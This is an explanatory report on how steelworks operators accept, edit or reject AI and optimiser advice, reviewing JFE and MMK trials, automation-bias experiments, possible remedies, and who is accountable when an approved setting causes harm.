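The Japanese steelmaker JFE has published the most useful evidence from a working furnace. Its guidance system helps operators keep the temperature of the liquid iron steady by adjusting the pulverised coal blown into the furnace, usually by 5 kilograms per tonne of iron. The original system forecast the temperature with a physical model. *An Operator Behavior Model for Thermal Control of Blast Furnace* (Hashimoto, Masuda and Yasuhara, 2022) added a neural network that imitates skilled operators, trained on past operation with the operators' mistakes relabelled as "hold". The system suggests a change if either model recommends one, but suggests holding the coal steady if they recommend changes in opposite directions.

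Over 12 days, operators "mostly followed" the combined advice. The team counted a suggestion as followed if the operators took a control action within an hour. Across 624 cases, the root mean square temperature error ten hours after the advice was 1.3 °C smaller when operators had followed it. Over the same period, the difference was only 0.1 °C for the physical model's advice alone.

Operators may have ignored the advice mainly when the furnace was already hard to control, so the 1.3 °C figure is not proof that ignoring the advice did harm.

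The definition of "followed" also includes changes that operators would have made without the advice. Before the neural network went into service, the team compared its output with what operators had done in 720 half-hourly records. The network recommended a change in about 23% of them. In 37% of those cases, the operators had made the same change within an hour without seeing the recommendation. The acceptance rate could therefore be more than a third even if operators never looked at the guidance screen.

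In the same test, the network agreed with the operators in 71% of records. The operators held the coal steady in 77% of records, so a program that always suggested holding would have agreed with them more often. The network was useful because it suggested some of the right changes and almost never pointed in the opposite direction to the operators. A plant that counts every "no change needed" as accepted advice will get a similarly inflated acceptance rate.

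JFE's work also shows that operators can be right to depart from advice. On the fifth day of the 12-day trial, the material in the furnace was not descending smoothly and the iron was heating up fast. The older physical model, which assumes a smooth descent, recommended holding the coal steady, while the neural network correctly recommended less. Three days later, after a change of ore, the physical model missed a fall in temperature and the network recommended more coal. An operator with only the physical model would have had to override it both times.

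A later JFE trial had practically no overrides, apparently by design. Masuda, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Automation on thermal control of blast furnace*, ran a new controller in a mode that required operators' approval, in case it malfunctioned. The operators pressed "accept" every time unless a preset condition for interrupting the trial applied: iron more than 35 °C too hot or 30 °C too cold, or more than two hours of reduced blast because of poor gas flow through the furnace. The root mean square temperature error was 1.6 °C smaller than under manual operation, but the trial couldn't show what the operators' judgement added.

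### Ferroalloys at Magnitogorsk

Magnitogorsk Iron and Steel Works (MMK) in Russia has tested a model that advises on ferroalloys, the expensive materials that give steel its required chemistry. Yandex Data Factory, a division of the internet company Yandex, built the model from the records of 200,000 heats, and it went into pilot production at the converter plant in summer 2016. MMK (2016) reported that preliminary tests pointed to average savings of 5% on ferroalloys, potentially worth more than 275 million roubles (about $4 million) a year. The two companies do not appear to have published how often operators accepted the advice.

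They did explain one reason for resistance. Lobachev (2017), in *The Data Science of Steel, or Data Factory to Help Steel Factory*, writes that the model tended to predict well, but that optimising on top of it gave recommendations that "often looked too unusual to the steel casters". The team tried a simple linear regression, which was easier to understand but less effective. It then combined the two:

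predicted chemistry = linear prediction + learned correction

The more complex model now predicted only the linear model's errors. If the linear model predicts 1.20% manganese and the correction for similar heats is −0.05, the combined prediction is 1.15%. This version was more accurate than either earlier one, and its main trends were familiar to the steelmakers.

The steelmakers may have been right to distrust the unusual recommendations. Like EMSTEEL's search, this one could favour recipes whose cost or risk the model underestimates, especially where it has little data. It is therefore reasonable to treat an unusual recommendation as a warning sign, although steelmakers who do so will also reject some real improvements.

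The final system gave a range of likely results for each element, and the optimiser weighed the cost of the alloys against the estimated probability that the steel would meet the specification. Operators can reasonably disagree about that trade-off. If six elements each have a 98% chance of being within limits, and their errors are independent, the whole heat has a chance of 0.98⁶, or about 89%. An operator who adds a little more alloy than the software recommends may want to raise that chance.

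MMK has since introduced AI advice for its blast furnaces. MMK (2024) reports that the system is 90% accurate, but this figure does not measure how often operators follow its suggestions.

### Measured overrides outside steelmaking

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that workers at Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some workers had information the software lacked and had a better solution. Others found the instructions too hard to carry out exactly. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

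The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised field experiment, the share of these packages that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their average packing time fell by 4.5%. Workers had often disagreed with the software about this group of packages, even though the overall rate was low. Furnace operators could similarly override few suggestions in total but many when the scrap is wet.

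In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*). Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, probably because past data predicted those sales poorly, and reduced it for older products. In steelmaking, the closest equivalent to a growing product may be a new grade of steel or an unfamiliar kind of scrap.

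Process industries often report how long a control system stays switched on. ABB's *Nippon Steel cement plant reports energy and quality improvements* describes a plant in Muroran, Japan, that runs automatically more than 90% of the time, with about 80% fewer manual interventions than before. These figures come from a supplier and describe closed-loop control rather than advice. Time in automatic mode also doesn't show why people switch a system off. If the remaining time includes most of the difficult hours, the system is less useful than the figure suggests.

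These rates can't substitute for the missing rate on steel furnaces. A packer who picks the wrong box wastes a few seconds and some cardboard, so the consequences of a mistake and the pressure to avoid one aren't comparable.

### Why operators reject advice

Operators often have information that the software lacks. JFE's operators look at the colour and particle size of the raw material, which the plant doesn't record, and act before the sensors show any effect. The imitation network could therefore lag behind them when conditions changed quickly. In the earlier burner-gas example, only the crew knew that the scrap was wet.

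Visible errors also reduce trust, sometimes by too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, the paper that named this effect, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes in laboratory forecasting tasks were less likely to choose it, even when it had forecast better than they had. A crew that remembers one dangerous suggestion may reject the next 20 good ones. Such caution is more reasonable at a furnace than in a laboratory, because a single error can destroy a wall panel.

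Even a small arithmetic error can make operators trust a system less. Klinger and colleagues reproduce a message from VAiron about iron that is 40 °C too cold. The rules call for 5.0 kilograms more fuel per tonne, plus 1.9 kilograms to offset earlier cuts that have yet to take effect. The total should be 6.9 kilograms, but the message gives 5.9. This may be only a misprint, but an operator who noticed it on shift would have good reason to doubt the next message.

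*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that people chose an imperfect algorithm over their own forecasts much more often when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This favours letting furnace operators edit suggestions within a narrow range, such as 2 megawatts either way. It also means that a higher edit rate may go with greater use of the system, which a combined rate for edits and rejections would hide.

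JFE has gone further by designing a screen that makes no suggestions for operators to reject. *A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators use the screen to try out possible changes and see the predicted results, then decide for themselves. One aim is to preserve the operators' skill. An override rate has no meaning for such a screen, so the plant would have to judge the quality of the decisions directly.

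Familiarity helps too. *Automatic Control of Hot Metal Temperature* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller designed to act much as JFE's operators do. It makes no change while the forecast temperature stays within 5 °C of the target, and otherwise changes the target coal rate by 2, 3, 4 or 5 kg per tonne. Although it imitated the operators' habits, it reduced the average temperature error in the plant by 4.6 °C compared with manual operation.

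Conflicting rewards are harder to fix through design. A crew with a bonus for tonnes per shift has a reason to reject a suggestion to reduce power that protects the lining but makes the heat two minutes longer. The crew loses part of its bonus, while the saving goes to the maintenance budget.

Fear of blame may also lead operators to reject suggestions. They tend to run a blast furnace warmer than necessary because iron can freeze in the bottom, and recovery takes more than a month. Siemens VAI estimates that saving 15 kilograms of coke per tonne is worth €6 million a year at a furnace making 2 million tonnes. If a freeze cost €60 million (an invented figure), one extra freeze in ten years would cancel the whole saving. The operator on shift would get little credit for the saved coke and much of the blame for the freeze, so rejecting advice to run cooler may be sensible for the operator even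 when it is bad for the company.

Operators also ignore advice because they are busy. Schroth, Hake and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system*, cite research on nuclear power plants to say that sometimes half of the alarms an operator receives are meaningless. A useful suggestion that arrives among such alarms may expire before anybody reads it. The paper proposes an assistant for paper mills that learns each time an operator confirms, rejects, corrects or adds to its advice. Such an assistant would need to treat expired suggestions separately from rejected ones, or it could mistake good advice for bad when operators were too busy to read it.

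### Designing advice that people will only sometimes follow

Most optimisers compute the best plan for an operator who will carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, instead model a person who follows each recommendation with some probability and otherwise acts as they normally would. They prove that recommendations that don't account for this can lead to much worse results than giving no advice.

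A two-step furnace plan illustrates the problem. Plan A saves 10 kilowatt-hours per tonne if the operator accepts both steps, but wastes 15 if they accept the first and reject the second. If they reject the first, the software withdraws the second and nothing changes. Plan B has one step and saves 5. If the operator accepts each step with probability p, the expected savings are:

Plan A: 10p² − 15p(1 − p)

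Plan B: 5p

If operators accept every suggestion, plan A saves twice as much as plan B. At 90% acceptance, plan A saves 6.75 and plan B saves 4.5. The plans are equal at 80%, and at 70% plan A saves only 1.75, compared with 3.5 for plan B. An optimiser that accounts for its acceptance rate would switch to the simpler plan B below 80%.

A fixed probability is a simplification, because operators do not reject suggestions at random. Software that learns to offer only the suggestions they accept can be harmful, however. If a crew always rejects power cuts that protect the wall panels, the software will stop suggesting those cuts, and the panels will wear out sooner even though the override rate falls. A plant should therefore keep showing safety-related suggestions however often operators reject them, and find out why they do.

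### What a plant should publish

A single percentage is not enough to judge how operators use a system. A plant could publish these figures instead:

- the share of furnace operating time when the tool was on, and the main reasons for switching it off
- the number of suggestions that operators accepted, edited, rejected, let expire and later reversed, with repeated messages grouped and "no change" advice kept separate
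- the share of each suggested change that survived editing
- how often operators make the same change when the software hides its advice
- the share of bad suggestions that operators reject, and the share of good ones
- all of these by shift, by phase of the heat, and by whether the suggestion raises or lowers the power

The fifth item is the most important and the hardest to measure, because somebody has to decide which suggestions were bad. One starting point is JFE's rule for operators' own mistakes. Under this rule, a cut in coal is wrong if the iron is more than 10 °C too cold ten hours later, and an increase is wrong if the iron is more than 10 °C too hot. The rule is objective, but operators may have had no way to foresee the outcome. It also can't be applied to a rejected suggestion, since nobody sees what the furnace would have done.

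Engineers could instead review a sample of suggestions using only the information available at the time, without knowing how the operator had answered. Suppose they check all 100 of the careful crew's rejections and find 45 bad suggestions, then check a random 300 of the crew's 900 approvals and find 2. That implies about 6 bad approvals in total, so the crew caught 45 of roughly 51 bad suggestions, or 88%. But because the engineers found only 2, the true number of bad approvals could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 18, which puts the share caught between 71% and 96%. Reviewing more rejections would not narrow that range, so any extra effort should go into reviewing approvals.

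## When do people approve suggestions they should reject?

People are more likely to approve a bad suggestion if they have never seen the system fail and if checking the suggestion takes effort. The evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and flight simulators, because no steelworks appears to have published how many bad suggestions its operators approve.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for following automated advice, or relying on the absence of an alarm, without enough checking. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

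A commission error could start with a faulty sensor that makes a hot wall panel look cool, so the software suggests raising the power from 60 to 70 megawatts. Another screen shows that the panel's cooling water is unusually warm, but the operator accepts the suggestion without checking that screen. An omission error could occur if the foam then collapses at 70 megawatts and the arc gets louder. No message appears, so the operator assumes all is well and leaves the power alone. The approval log does not record the omission error because there was no suggestion to accept or reject.

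An operator who approves a bad setting might have chosen it unaided, so a mistaken approval is not always automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated control room

The experiments closest to a furnace control room took place at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a valve stuck or a sensor failed. The student then had to find the fault and order the right repair while doing two small side tasks.

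Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had one of three versions of an aid that named the likely fault. The first gave only the diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed, much like a furnace system with an accept button. The researchers told all 42 that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

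In the experiment, the aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong once. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 unaided students (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault. The number who followed the wrong diagnosis was similar for all three versions of the aid, at six, seven and five out of 14.

Skipped checks explain less than half of these errors. Eleven of the 18 students had opened all the readings needed to show that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent the same time as before. They seem to have looked at the contradictory numbers without taking them in.

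A second experiment, with 88 students, tested that explanation by stopping the simulation right after the decision and asking the students what they had seen. Of the eleven who had followed a wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower.

A furnace log showing that an operator opened the panel-temperature chart before approving a suggestion is weak evidence that the operator really checked the suggestion. The time the operator spent on the chart may be better evidence. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which used a simulated formaldehyde plant and four kinds of operator support, found that some measures of operators' behaviour helped predict whether they would respond correctly to an alarm.

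### Pilots, nurses and cadets

Results from students may not apply to professionals such as furnace operators. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots in an arrangement close to advisory mode, in which the automation proposed actions and the pilot could refuse them. Each pilot flew eight descents, each with a conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure.

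People did worst at catching errors when the instruction itself was sound but the automation carried it out wrongly, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson's *Risks of Cockpit Automation* describes how some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot selects a different runway, and pilots often don't notice. A furnace operator could approve a power cut without noticing that the same message also reduces the carbon injection that keeps the slag foaming. The message should therefore list every setting that will change.

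People may approve a wrong suggestion even when they have information the software lacks. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel movements that contradicted it. The wrong aid harmed their performance more when it recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was. Similarly, a furnace operator who hears an unstable arc might still approve a suggestion to increase power.

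The design of the aid may make a large difference. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion, and the AI favoured Hanover, which was running out of capacity. One group of eight pilots had no AI, and three other groups of eight each had a different kind of AI support. Between one and six pilots in each group chose Hanover, though groups this small give only a rough idea of the effect.

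In a larger recent healthcare experiment, described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern for patients from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50–60%, but the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%. The score must therefore be able to go below zero, presumably when people worry more about stable patients than about emergencies.

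Other research suggests that experts are harder to mislead when doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Among the studies that did find bias, it was much weaker under similar conditions. Many of the stronger effects came from studies of paid online workers, who had little reason to check the suggestions.

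*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, cadets' odds of following it were about 61% lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, sex, practice results and attitudes to AI. For example, if 30% of the public followed the wrong advice, about 14% of cadets would.

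Furnace crews will probably do better than the Berlin students, because they know their equipment and have to live with the results. But the Boeing pilots were also experts doing a realistic task, and they still missed many conflicts.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers expect that the more automation does for people, the worse they cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They cite their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in which more automation was correlated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34).

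The second correlation strengthened to −0.90 in experiments that compared aids that only inform with aids that also recommend or carry out actions. This adds little independent evidence of a risk in super-operator systems, which do recommend actions, because only two of those experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory. One is the 56-student experiment described above. The other is reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011).

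In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the fault was in a plant valve and that the computerised procedures helping the operators kept working. They also doubt that eight crews per condition were enough to detect an effect, but accept that nobody yet knows how far the laboratory results apply to complex real work.

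The distinction in the reply matters for furnace approvals. Good advice during a water leak could help a crew even if the system is highly automated. The nuclear experiment tested something similar, so it provides little evidence about what crews do when the advice is wrong.

### One bad suggestion in ten shifts

If a system makes 20 suggestions a shift and one in 200 is bad, an approver sees a bad one about once every ten shifts. The chance of going 30 shifts without one is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. If each check takes a minute, the approver spends an average of 200 minutes on checks for each bad suggestion.

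Bad advice was about ten times as common in the first Berlin experiment, where one diagnosis in 19 was wrong, and 43% of the students with an aid still followed it. The second experiment compared runs of five and 20 correct diagnoses and did not find that students became less careful after the longer run. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong advice after the short run and three of 22 after the long one, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 20 correct diagnoses took only two hours, so this is weak evidence about whether furnace crews become less careful over months of good suggestions.

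If crews check less as a system improves, some of the improvement is lost. Suppose a better model cuts bad suggestions from 5 to 1 in every 1,000, but the share that crews catch falls from 80% to 30%. Bad approvals then fall only 30%, from 1 to 0.7 per 1,000 suggestions, even though the model makes 80% fewer bad suggestions.

Because errors are rare, it is also hard to measure how well an approver catches them. Somebody who works 200 shifts a year would see about 20 bad suggestions. Even if engineers could identify all 20 afterwards, they would have too few to tell reliably whether the person usually catches 60% or 80% of bad suggestions.

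### Time pressure, night shifts and several furnaces

Olson and Sarter found that time pressure made pilots miss more conflicts. Research that Olson reviews in *Risks of Cockpit Automation* suggests this is because people in a hurry use less information, examine it less deeply and tend to stick to one strategy. The wider evidence is mixed, however. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task.

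According to the same review, people perform worst when they have too little or too much to do. Cockpit automation tended to make quiet periods quieter and busy ones busier, and a furnace system could do the same.

Supervising several furnaces would make this worse. If the system makes 20 suggestions per furnace in an eight-hour shift, an operator with one furnace receives one every 24 minutes on average, and an operator with three receives one every 8 minutes. If suggestions arrive at random and each takes two minutes to check, the chance that another arrives during a check rises from 8% to 22%. Suggestions would probably cluster at the difficult stages of a heat, so they could overlap more often than this.

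Night work could make operators either less or more likely to approve suggestions. The earlier experiment in which tired people were less likely to switch on automation suggests that a night crew might ignore good advice. It might also accept advice without checking, because pressing a button is easier than opening three charts. There seem to be no published figures on which happens more often at furnaces, so a plant would need to compare its own day and night approvals.

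### How operators lose skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation removes the routine work that keeps people skilled, even though they must still take over when something unusual happens. An operator who seldom chooses a power setting may also find it harder to recognise a bad one.

The Berlin results support part of this. After three 40-minute sessions with an aid, the students went back to working alone. Those who had carried out the actions themselves controlled the system better than at the start, while those whose aid had acted for them became slightly worse. All three groups kept their ability to diagnose faults. This would suggest that furnace operators lose the skill of running a heat before they lose the ability to judge a suggestion, but two hours is too short to show what happens over a year.

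Operators' awareness of the plant may decline before their skill does. Another experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant gave AI suggestions to 25 of 48 volunteers, most of them students. Those with suggestions reacted faster in two of three emergencies, but they did worse on questions during the task about what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The suggestions were sound, so the experiment did not test whether less awareness leads people to approve bad ones.

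### When following the advice is the better choice

An approver who sometimes follows wrong advice could still make fewer mistakes than one who never does. In the first Berlin experiment, students without an aid identified about 91% of faults correctly, while students with a working aid identified nearly all of them. Over the 18 faults with good advice and the one with bad advice, students would average about 1.7 mistakes without the aid and 0.4 with it. If people kept following 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid could be wrong about one time in five before it stopped reducing mistakes.

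*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar pattern in air traffic control. People who had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths were more accurate with an aid than alone when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

Adding a person to a good system can also make results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (a study of time pressure, not the 2012 Berlin paper with the same main title) likewise found that people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

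These averages usually treat every mistake as equally costly, but a steelworks can't. Rejecting a suggestion makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × S,

where p is the chance that the suggestion is bad, L is the loss if the operator accepts a bad one, and S is the saving from a good one. With the earlier invented figures of €2,000 and €50, the operator should reject any suggestion with more than a 2.4% chance of being bad. An operator who followed this rule perfectly would still reject many good suggestions.

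The rule also shows how strong a warning sign has to be. If one suggestion in 200 is bad, an odd arc sound justifies rejecting a risky power increase when the sound is at least five times as common with bad suggestions as with good ones. For a small gas change that could lose only €100, the sign would have to be about 100 times as common. Crews should therefore reject a risky power increase on weaker evidence than a minor gas change.

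### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Almost all the tests of remedies took place outside steelmaking. The exception, a test of the oxygen-plant training tool described earlier, involved only two novices.

Warning people is the easiest remedy, but it does not seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses the EU law's provision that people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Although the Berlin students were explicitly warned that day, 43% of them followed the wrong diagnosis.

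Explanations have a mixed record. In the Ohio State experiment, some participants saw notes on the patient data that could have shown them the prediction was wrong. The notes had very little influence compared with the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that showing operators what the automation was doing helped when it controlled single components, but not when it carried out whole procedures. A suggestion to change one furnace setting is closer to the first case, so a short reason might help more there than with a plan that changes power, oxygen and carbon together.

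None of these studies directly tests whether showing the model's confidence helps. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the red bar at Ohio State showed the predicted chance of an emergency as a percentage, and people followed it when it was wrong. An accurate confidence figure could still help furnace operators, but a falsely high one, as in the earlier wet-scrap example, could make them more likely to approve a bad suggestion.

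Better evidence supports making checks easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. In Berlin, students opened 97.6% of the readings they needed when a check involved two, but completed only 91.1% of the steps for the most complex checks. A furnace screen could show the panel temperature and its recent trend beside each suggestion to raise the power, but it also has to be readable. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page missed the error on it because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

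Operators could also choose a setting before they see the advice. The time-pressure study found that an aid reduced the harm from hurrying only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. If an operator entered 62 megawatts and the software then showed 75, the gap would be a reason to look again. Choosing first takes time, so it suits melting plans better than urgent power cuts. A plant could ask operators to do this for a random sample of suggestions, which would also show how often they abandon a good setting for a bad one.

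Practice with planted errors has the strongest evidence. In the second Berlin experiment, half the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When it failed again later, two of those 44 followed the wrong advice, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The students who had seen it fail early slowly regained trust in the aid over 15 or 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking carefully. The numbers are small and the experiment lasted only a few hours, so a plant can't assume that one training session would protect a crew for a year.

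*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting errors during real work to see whether people catch them, with a debriefing afterwards and new checklists if several people miss the same error. It gives a hypothetical military example and does not report a test. For furnace operators, such drills are safer in a simulator. If a steelworks planted errors in live operation, the software would have to block any that the operator accepted, and crews might start to assume that every strange suggestion is a harmless test.

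Regular heats without advice should help keep skills fresh, though nobody seems to have established how many a crew needs. In the earlier example, the system saved €450 a day over 25 heats, or €18 a heat, so one heat without advice on each of three shifts would cost only €54 a day. These heats could also be the comparison group in a trial of the system. On some other heats, operators could enter accepted settings by hand, since the Berlin students who carried out the actions themselves kept improving.

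A plant could instead ask for approval only for the suggestions that matter most. If 16 of the 20 suggestions in a shift are small gas changes within safe limits, the software could make those itself and leave four power increases for the operator. Twenty minutes of checking would then allow five minutes for each suggestion instead of one. None of the experiments above tests this arrangement on its own. The operator would also see bad suggestions even less often. If one suggestion in 200 is bad, an operator who checks four a shift would see a bad one about once every 50 shifts, so the crew would need practice with planted errors even more.

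## Who is accountable when an approved setting causes harm?

No published accident seems to involve a furnace crew approving a harmful suggestion from an AI system. The case below and all its figures are invented.

At 02:40 on a night shift, a super-operator system suggests raising the power from 60 to 70 megawatts for six minutes. The message shows the hottest wall panel at 40 °C and predicts that it will reach 80 °C, just inside the plant's limit of 82 °C. The operator has 90 seconds to respond and accepts after 20. But the panel's sensor is reading 25 degrees too low, so the panel reaches about 105 °C. Its cooling fails, and it burns through and leaks water into the furnace. Steam throws slag out of the furnace door and burns a worker who is taking a sample.

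| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | The panel reading looked normal. Another screen, which the operator did not open, showed unusually warm cooling water. | Opened the other screen or rejected the increase |
| Supervisor | The crew was one person short. | Kept people away from the door while the power was rising |
| Employer | Maintenance staff had replaced the sensor nine days earlier without calibrating it, and a day-shift operator had reported odd readings. | Calibrated the sensor or stopped using the tool until somebody had |
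| Software supplier | The same kind of fault had misled its model at another plant. | Made the software compare the panel reading with the water temperature |
| Integrator (the firm that connected the software to the furnace) | The water temperature was available, but the contract did not include connecting it. | Connected it or displayed it beside the accept button |

Any one of the five could probably have prevented the injury, so asking whose action was necessary for the accident does not single anyone out. However, the operator had a minute and a half to prevent it, while the employer had nine days and the supplier had months.

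### Answering, blame and liability

Answering for a decision means explaining it to someone entitled to ask. The operator has to answer for pressing "accept", because only they can say what they saw and thought. Blame is the judgement that a person acted badly, while legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or exposure to a penalty. An operator may deserve some blame but owe nothing in law, and a supplier may have to pay even if nobody proves it was careless.

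*Don't blame me* (2026) argues that people are usually morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and knew enough about what they were doing. It reports a drone experiment in which people overseeing the system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

The furnace operator clearly meets the causal condition. It is less clear that the operator knew enough, because the message showed a false reading and the reading that contradicted it was on another screen. The operator deserves some blame, but less than if the water temperature had been next to the approval button. The employer had better information, since its own staff had reported the odd readings.

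### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame for something they barely controlled, protecting the system's reputation. The title compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, which stayed full. They concluded the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe that repeatedly clogged.

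Elish also describes how certification can push blame towards the operator. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's. A furnace supplier could similarly argue that its software worked as designed because it gave the operator 90 seconds to respond. In 2015 the carmaker Tesla proposed that drivers approve automatic lane changes by clicking the turn signal, which is even closer to an accept button.

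Elish chose these few well-known accidents to illustrate an idea, and they do not show how often it happens. She also writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the news broke only after months of inquiries. In the furnace case, the accident is immediately visible and the operator had a warning one screen away, so the operator is more exposed to blame than the Therac-25 technicians were.

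### Can an approver make a flawed tool look safe?

Green (2021) argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He says the policies then make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability by pointing to the person who made the final decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, also questions whether having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability.

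Both are about government, but the argument applies fairly easily to a furnace. Suppose the supplier's manual says that operators must verify every suggestion. Adding that sentence costs the supplier nothing, and it may lead a plant to buy a tool that cannot detect a faulty sensor. If there is an accident, the supplier can quote the sentence to blame the operator.

Green would require institutions to justify a tool before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit that justification to democratic public review. A steelworks could gather this evidence by testing in a simulator how many bad suggestions its crews catch. Democratic review has no obvious equivalent in a private company, although a works council, which represents employees, could review the test results.

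The reply to Green is that a named approver can be a real safeguard if the plant gives that person what the job needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. The furnace operator had the power to reject the increase but had poor access to information. The operator's self-control may have been weaker at 02:40 on a short-staffed shift, and a tonnage bonus could have affected their intentions.

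Green's objection is persuasive when a plant names an approver and changes nothing else. It is much weaker when the plant also puts the water temperature on the approval screen, allows time to read it and supports operators who reject suggestions. The plant still has to test whether the safeguard works, because the Berlin experiments showed that a warning to check is not enough. *Don't blame me* adds that telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends helps protect them from being scapegoated.

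### The Port Talbot explosion

On 8 November 2001, No. 5 Blast Furnace at the Corus steelworks in Port Talbot, Wales, exploded. Three employees died and 12 other people were severely injured. The accident involved no AI, but the Health and Safety Executive's official report, *The explosion of No. 5 Blast Furnace, Corus UK Ltd, Port Talbot*, shows how investigators weigh a crew's decisions against a company's systems.

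The trouble began the previous morning, when electrical maintenance caused a voltage drop and a cooling-water pump cut out. The company had fitted a new motor to that pump in 1996 without adjusting its overload protection. The standby pump started but failed within seconds. For 10 to 12 minutes the furnace had only about 55% of the cooling water it needed, and some of its coolers burned out. The crew did not find the leaks until evening, by which time 50 to 80 tonnes of water may have entered the furnace.

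The crew then tried to bring the chilled furnace back into operation. At 12:50 the next day, hydrogen in the furnace gas, which was normally below 2%, passed 7%. This was a sign that more water was getting in. At a meeting at 16:00, experienced staff recognised that molten metal might break out, but they decided to continue until morning. The furnace exploded at about 17:13.

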